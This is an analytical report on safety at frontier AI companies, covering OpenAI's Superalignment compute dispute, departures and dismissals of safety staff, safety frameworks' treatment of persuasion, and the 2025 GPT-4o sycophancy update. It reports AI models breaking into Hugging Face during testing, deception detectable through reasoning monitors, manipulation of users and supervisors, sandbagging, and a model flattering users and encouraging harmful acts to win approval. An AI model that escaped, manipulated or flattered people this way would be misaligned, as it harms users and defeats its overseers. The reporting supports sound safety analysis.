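Kahn interviewed about six people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said it never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total under any interpretation. The team got its computing power from the ordinary company budget, which executives reassess every quarter. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" capacity, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

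The team still published some work. In December 2023, it described experiments in which a less capable AI model successfully controlled a more capable one, a rough stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. But one source said the shortage stopped the team's more ambitious projects.

The New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. A company could defend even that figure by reading the promise as allowing most of the computing power to come in the fourth year. OpenAI closed the team before the end of its first year, so no one found out whether more would have come later.

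Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff forced his return. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's co-leader, had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the start. The sources all agreed on the main point. All spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

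In May 2024 Sutskever left, and Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as wanting the company to spend "much more of our bandwidth" on the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring and the effects on society among the neglected subjects, along with superalignment, so he wasn't concerned only with the most distant risks.

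OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25 and said it was redistributing their work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described relying more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to make later ones safe, and said they would delay a model's release if it needed more safety work. Neither the closure nor their reply explains the missing computing power.

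OpenAI could argue that it promised the 20% to the problem rather than to the Superalignment team. It had called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work by other teams toward the 20%. It has not published figures that would let anyone check this.

### The teams that followed

Others who worked on long-term risk also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned after losing trust in the company's leaders, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). His estimate depends on whom he counted as doing such work. Miles Brundage, who had led the work on "AGI readiness", or how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for such systems, left in October 2024.

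OpenAI had by then created a mission alignment team to promote its goal of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. It also described the team's purpose more technically, as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Gizmodo thought the team seemed to be Superalignment's successor, but a team of seven promoting the company's mission is a poor replacement for a research programme meant to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips. The company confirmed that it had moved the members to other roles, Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left that summer.

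In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. In a memo that WIRED obtained, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so "the demands on safety continue to increase". According to The Next Web, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

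Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a merger helps long-term work. Safety researchers may learn about new models earlier and get easier access to chips. But the person who settles disputes between safety and research now has targets for both. Chen gave the pace of releases as the reason for the merger. That is a reason to do more safety work on each new model, but it doesn't obviously favour research that takes years.

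OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team the same summer, which the company denies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company divided the team's work among other teams and called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI's head of ethics and its chief revenue officer left in the same period, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites one person as saying that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. The departures extended beyond safety staff, and some of the safety staff who left over these years had worked on present harms, including Andrea Vallone, who had led research on users' mental health.

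### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

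OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose them, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

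The three dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, defended their conduct, and each of them also posted a short explanation on X:

- **Korbak** wrote on X, as Forlini reported, that the company had told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation while it was going on.
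- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. In a post on X quoted by ABC News, he said he believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

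In the letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that the article would have hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Their concern about Astra illustrates a conflict between short-term and long-term interests. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or another AI model can read it for signs of deception. Korbak had been investigating why this works less well for models of Astra's class. If a new design makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, the company benefits at the next release, while the harm comes later, when a more autonomous model does something that nobody notices. The three asked frontier companies not to make changes that weaken monitoring for as long as they rely on it for safety.

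The public evidence doesn't show who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI may know of violations that it can't describe without breaking confidences, and the researchers have reason to defend their own accounts. Wang's account is the easiest to check, since OpenAI should have a record of her requests to the IT department. OpenAI may also have enforced a genuine rule about sharing information, but one that mainly affects people whose work requires them to talk to outsiders. That could make staff more cautious about sharing safety findings, even if the company didn't intend it.

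*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial exception, but METR could write it only because OpenAI had invited it in. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end this cooperation, but it has not done so so far. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR as one of four outside organisations that will work inside the company, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

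### Why long-term work loses contests for computing power

OpenAI's promise could have failed even if everyone there meant it in July 2023, because the budget process that Kahn describes would probably have undermined it anyway. A company that reassesses computing power every quarter would review a four-year programme 16 times. If the programme has a 90% chance of keeping its share at each review, and the reviews are independent, it has about a 19% chance of keeping that share for all four years.

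Product deadlines make each of those rounds harder. If a product team and a long-term safety team want the same thousand chips for six weeks, the product team can say that without them a release will slip by a month, a competitor will launch first and the company will lose a specific amount in sales. The long-term team can say only that its results will arrive six weeks later, which hardly matters to a four-year programme. The executives may be right to favour the product team that quarter, but if they make the same choice every quarter, the long-term team never gets the chips. A fixed share is supposed to prevent this by removing the need to decide each quarter, but it can do so only if someone has defined the share and has the authority to enforce it.

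Work that produces results this quarter is also easier to justify. A team that reduces a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers from 5% to 2% can show the figures to an executive who knows nothing about the method. OpenAI's standard for solving superalignment included evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community, and it's hard to say how a progress report would show that a team was 10% of the way there. Testing current models, as Altman and Brockman prefer, has a scientific advantage because researchers can find out quickly when an idea is wrong. But an executive who always prefers work with fast feedback will neglect problems that give no feedback until it is too late.

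A third difficulty is that most of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company. In a hypothetical case, a safety project would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm to the world, $10 million of which would fall on OpenAI. If the same chips could earn $50 million in a product, a company that counts only its own gains would choose the product, although the safety project is worth 20 times as much to the world as a whole. OpenAI planned to share Superalignment's results and help make other companies' models safe, which was generous but widened the gap between its own benefit and the world's. Economists would expect any company in this position to do too little safety research.

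OpenAI benefited early from the announcement, which attracted attention and invited researchers to apply, whereas it would have supplied the computing power over four years. A company therefore gets part of the reward for such a promise before keeping it, though this is not evidence of bad faith.

Long-term safety work gets more support when the danger appears in a model the company already has. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI accepted costly monitoring and paused training, and Anthropic moved staff to safety when it delayed a training run in November 2026. Executives can see the damage from an incident much as they can see the damage from a late product. By 2026 Altman had little enthusiasm for the older kind of research. He told the New Yorker, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety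 projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that AI companies' safety papers were mostly not about harm to today's users, which is surprising if long-term work usually loses to short-term work. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

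The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "risk" to find safety papers. They had an OpenAI model check the results and sort each paper into one of eight categories. Company research was increasingly concentrated in two of these, alignment and model testing, most of which happens before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

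Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for terms connected with high-risk uses and harms:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
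| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects account for about 4% of the companies' papers and only 6% of the universities', so part of the neglect is common to both. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four papers in the collection examined how companies moderate and filter their models' output. Accuracy is the one large subject on which companies nearly kept up, perhaps because paying customers notice wrong answers.

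Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies how its product harms people creates evidence for lawsuits against itself. They also blame an ideology of existential risk, an explanation similar to the argument that long-term worries distract from present harm. OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment fits the commercial explanation better, because a company that set its research agenda out of fear of extinction would be unlikely to have refused computing power to the team working most directly on that risk.

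The alignment category covers deception and power-seeking by AI models, but also anything that makes a model more helpful or better at following instructions. So the large number of alignment papers doesn't mean that long-term risk gets most of the effort. Companies may well be neglecting both harm to current users and the control of much later systems, while putting most of their work into whatever improves the next release. That would explain why present harms seem short of effort when papers are counted by category, even though the count of chips at OpenAI points to a shortage of work on long-term risk.

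Counting papers has other weaknesses. A paper may represent a week's work by one person or a year's work by a large team. Engineers who detect abuse or respond to complaints may publish nothing, and Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publication, so a company's papers are a biased sample of what its staff do. The keyword search is also crude. For the category of behaviour, it used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", so it could miss a paper about suicidal users that contained none of them. The collection left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models. It also seems to have missed the main version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. The collection ends in March 2025, before much of the recent work on AI agents.

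Figures for staff or computing power would be more informative, but companies rarely publish them, and the available ones measure different things. Kokotajlo counted people at one company in 2024, and the New Yorker's 1–2% describes one team. Constantin estimates that the monitoring OpenAI made compulsory in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing power of its most capable training runs. That is similar to the share OpenAI promised in 2023, but it is used to monitor the model now in training, while Superalignment's share was meant for research on systems that did not exist yet.

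## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify the risk of AI persuasion

Safety work doesn't have to compete for computing power every quarter when a rule requires it before the next release. A company that has promised to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons will find the chips for the test, because it can't launch the model until the test is done. Safety frameworks consist largely of rules like this. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published one.

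The frameworks cover only some harms, and companies disagree about which to include. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do, from its framework. Google DeepMind added a version of it to its own framework that September.

### How a safety framework works

Companies use different vocabulary for their frameworks, but the procedure is similar. In OpenAI's version of April 2025, it works like this for biology:

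1. **Choose the categories.** OpenAI decides which abilities could lead to severe harm and describes how the harm would come about.
2. **Set thresholds.** A model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021.
3. **Test the model.** Automated tests give a first indication. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals. If the result is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study.
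4. **Apply protections.** If the model has crossed the threshold, staff work out the ways in which it could contribute to an attack, choose safeguards against each and measure how well they work.
5. **Decide.** The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions. The company's leadership then makes the decision.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each of them, because a model might otherwise cross the main threshold before the next full round of tests.

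A framework lists the harms that can stop a release, and nobody compares one harm with another at any step. The formula in the worked example needed a probability and a size for every harm, and one uncertain number could reverse the ranking. OpenAI doesn't need to know whether a biological attack is 1% or 5% likely to decide that a model which can guide beginners through making a pathogen needs protections. But if a harm isn't on the list, nobody has to show before the launch that the model won't cause it, however large the harm might be.

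### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI presented the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

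OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** Without frontier AI, the same attacker could not cause the harm on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
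- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI wrote that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't go through the criteria one by one. Whether persuasion meets them depends on the kind of persuasion.

AI persuasion seems a plausible cause of severe harm. A model could talk millions of people out of taking a vaccine during an epidemic, or help a foreign government swing an election.

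The risk from AI persuasion is only partly **measurable**. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's opinion, but there are many steps between a changed opinion and thousands of deaths, and they depend on many other things. The path from helping someone grow a virus to causing an outbreak isn't simple either, but fewer of its steps depend on public opinion.

Whether persuasion is "net new" depends on who is doing it. Propaganda is very old, but talking individually with a million people used to be expensive. At ten minutes each, a million conversations take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 83 full-time staff. A government could have paid for that in 2021, but a small extremist group probably couldn't. Since OpenAI's criterion mentions the attacker and the cost, persuasion by small groups seems to meet it.

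The hardest criteria to meet together are **severe** and **instantaneous or irremediable**. Suppose that a model talks to 100 million people about a vaccine and persuades 0.5% of them to refuse it. If one in 250 of those 500,000 people dies as a result, the model has contributed to 2,000 deaths, which would satisfy OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the deaths would happen over months, so health authorities would have time to notice the campaign and respond. An election won by deception is decided in one night and may be impossible to reverse for years, but OpenAI defines severity in casualties and dollars, and there is no obvious way to measure the harm of a stolen election in either.

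OpenAI can defend excluding persuasion under its own criteria, but only because of how it set them. A company that counted lasting damage to a democracy as a severe harm would probably have kept persuasion on the list.

OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "research categories", an intermediate group for risks that don't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to this group because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The group also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

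OpenAI addresses persuasion through other rules. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. Customers may not use them for political campaigning or lobbying, and staff investigate influence operations and shut them down. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and said it supported labelling AI-generated content and state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

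Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, said the company "appears to be shifting its approach".

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for what it calls harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model reaches this level if it can do so over the course of its interactions with people, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

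Google doesn't define "severe" in deaths or dollars, so a manipulated election could count. That is probably part of why the two companies reached different results, but they also drew different conclusions from the speed of the harm. Google accepts that manipulation does its damage more slowly than other kinds of misuse, and that society can defend itself. Its framework treats these as reasons not to demand very expensive security against theft of the model, but still keeps manipulation on its list of risks. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, the company tracks a risk only if the harm would be fast or irreversible.

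Google's approach seems better in this respect. A company can reasonably spend less on preventing a slow harm, but it still has a reason to find out whether its model can cause that harm. Google also recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks, even though the harm from manipulation is slow.

However, the threshold may have little practical effect. Google calls it exploratory, says research on severe manipulation is at an early stage and warns that the threshold may change considerably. It hasn't said how large a change in belief counts as "substantial". In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons and misaligned models but not manipulation, so a model that slightly misleads very many people could remain below the only threshold that applies.

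If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal review body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model publicly. Google doesn't require a safety case for internal use when the risk is misuse, such as manipulation, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

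### Testing whether a model can manipulate people

A test for manipulation needs human participants, because an automated test can show that a model uses a manipulative tactic but not that the tactic works. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of this kind, and Google DeepMind (2026) described the method in March 2026. Researchers record each participant's attitude to a question and then assign people at random to one of three groups:

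- a comparison group without AI
- a group that deals with a model under "explicit steering"
- a group that deals with a model under "non-explicit steering"

Afterwards they measure the attitude again, see whether participants also behave differently, ask them to fill in a survey, and debrief them.

The method measures efficacy, or how well the manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily the model attempts it. If attitudes move by two points out of 100 in the group without AI and by six points in a group with it, the model accounts for about four points. Propensity matters because a model that manipulates people when nobody has told it to is dangerous even without a malicious user. It might also mislead the staff who supervise it, so the test is relevant to long-term risk too.

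The headlines that ChatGPT rewrote for Hoes and Gilardi moved readers' ratings of catastrophic risk by up to 7% of the scale, a noticeable effect for a few minutes' reading. But the control group read nothing, so the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT's wording was more persuasive than a journalist's.

Even a well-designed experiment measures a model's effect on people, not the harm that results. For example, a model might change the vote of 1% of the people it talks to. If it talks to two million voters, it changes 20,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election but not most others, though the model's ability is the same in both cases. A change in attitude measured right after a conversation may also fade within weeks, or grow stronger if the person talks to the model every day, and a single session can't show which will happen.

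In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI argued that companies can best address many manipulation risks by monitoring a model after release rather than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for organised influence campaigns, which depend on fake accounts and an audience as well as a message. A company can see that one customer is generating posts for 500 accounts, which no test before release could reveal. The argument is less convincing when a model gradually changes its users' views without any malicious customer, since there is no suspicious account to find. Monitoring also begins only once people are exposed, and a company can't monitor the copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

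### Where slow and widespread harm goes

OpenAI's criteria don't sort risks by time horizon. OpenAI tracks biological and cyber misuse, which were medium-term risks when it wrote the criteria in 2025. It also tracks AI self-improvement, which is a long-term risk in the sense used here because its worst outcome is that people lose control of much more capable systems. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category partly because the harm might be irremediable.

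Most short-term harms do not meet the threshold. Biased hiring software affects people one at a time, a false answer rarely kills thousands, and a flattering chatbot may harm a user only after months of conversation. These harms can be widespread, and their total may be very large, but no single event is severe enough, so they all fall under ordinary product policy.

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for the harms its framework tracks, so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It pointed out that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A framework that tracked every harm would also be slow to apply, and staff might start to treat the tests as a formality.

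The two systems differ mainly in who has to prove what, and when. For a tracked category, the safety staff must test the model and report to the advisory group before the company can release it. Under product policy, the company writes rules for the model and its users, then looks for violations and fixes them. Someone who thinks a new model is too persuasive can still object to the launch, but has no threshold to cite and must win the argument before a deadline. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in a similar position when it asked for chips.

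Slow harm can also become irremediable without anyone noticing at the time. In the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh described, many small disruptions weaken a society until it can't recover from the next shock. Persuasion could contribute to that, for example by making people distrust accurate news. By the time the damage was irremediable and so met OpenAI's fifth criterion, it would be too late to start tracking it.

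### The current frameworks

| Company | Current version | What it tracks | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), which the company is rewriting | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Not tracked; product rules apply |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Exploratory threshold |
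| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No threshold; usage policy applies |

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin reported that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

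The break-in showed that any framework that adds protections when a model crosses a danger threshold works only if the company notices in time. OpenAI's new monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 framework, which seems to remain in force.

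Apart from the lower tier, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework raised the recommended security for all three kinds of misuse and put misalignment and AI research in one category. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, notes that version 3.1 was the company's only update without a press release.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic does consider manipulation in one place. A developer who wants to show that a model won't sabotage its work can offer evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate users. Here, Anthropic treats manipulation as a sign of misalignment rather than a service that a propagandist might buy.

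Since February 2026, the policy has also required a roadmap of safety goals, some with dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI research should go.

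Anthropic calls these goals public targets that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". Each goal sets a deadline for finishing a protection, whereas a threshold requires protection whenever a model reaches a certain ability. If a dangerous model is ready three months before the deadline, the goal alone doesn't stop its release.

### Companies that rewrite their own limits

A company can change its own safety rules when they become inconvenient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Fortune reported that he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases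 a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic still described the policy as this kind of commitment in May 2025. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it couldn't commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still makes a narrower pledge. If it has a highly capable model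 and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

The usual defence of such revisions is that companies wrote the first rules before they had any experience with them. Anthropic (2026) defended version 3.0 this way, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. Several revisions support this defence. In the policy's first year, Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months and was once three days late because its staff were improving the tests. It extended the interval to six months so that they wouldn't have to rush. Anthropic (2026) also explained that its methods couldn't reliably measure a safety margin in the old policy. In April 2026, the company clarified a threshold for AI research after readers noticed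 that it had two possible interpretations.

But this defence applies only when a company changes a rule because of something it has learned. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause mainly because of competitors, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI removed persuasion because of new criteria, and didn't cite any finding that its models were less persuasive than it had feared. Both companies may still have been right, but neither change is an example of revising a rule in response to better evidence about the danger.

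In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, and promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached one. The timing looks bad, since a company is most tempted to loosen a limit when it has a valuable model that exceeds it. But OpenAI also paused some training and made expensive monitoring compulsory in the same weeks, so it wasn't simply making things easier for itself.

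Anthropic's board has to approve revisions to its framework, and the company publishes marked-up copies of most of them. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and leaves approval to its own governance bodies. Outside rules are harder for a company to rewrite. A year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European requirements. That document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets out three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, so OpenAI has yet to say how manipulative a model would have to be before the company held it back.

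## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and harm to users

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework and released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025).

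Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by giving answers that look better to raters but aren't. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated GPT-4o went beyond flattery, the mild form of sycophancy, and also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave.

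### How training on approval produced flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer at once, covering whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

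The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. The main reward signal scores an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 5, while users score the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9.

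| Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

If one training change raises the weight given to approval from 20% to 30%, training still favours the honest answer, and testing that change alone reveals no problem. But if two such changes together raise the weight to 40%, training favours flattery.

The timing of the feedback makes this worse. A user presses thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer but may not lose their savings by following it until a year later. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

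### Why the update passed review

OpenAI described the checks that a new version of ChatGPT's model went through at the time:

| Check | What it covered | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good results |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some thought it seemed slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
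| Frontier risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Severe harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company hadn't made that work part of its launch process. It tested for invented facts and deception, but mostly to track progress, and a bad result would not directly stop a launch. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users, but a chatbot can also encourage a delusion in a user who means no harm.

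The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. A few experienced testers had a bad feeling about the update, and OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold it back when its scores were good. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

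The trial could hardly have corrected the mistake, because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-up ratings will look better in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

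OpenAI had spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages, whereas this update went from a small trial to full release in two days. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, which it could not have done with GPT-2, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some had already followed the model's advice.

### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only indirect or a matter of judgement and user trials look good
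- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to testers who talk with the model
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- improve its automated tests and user trials
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI said it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a primary focus.

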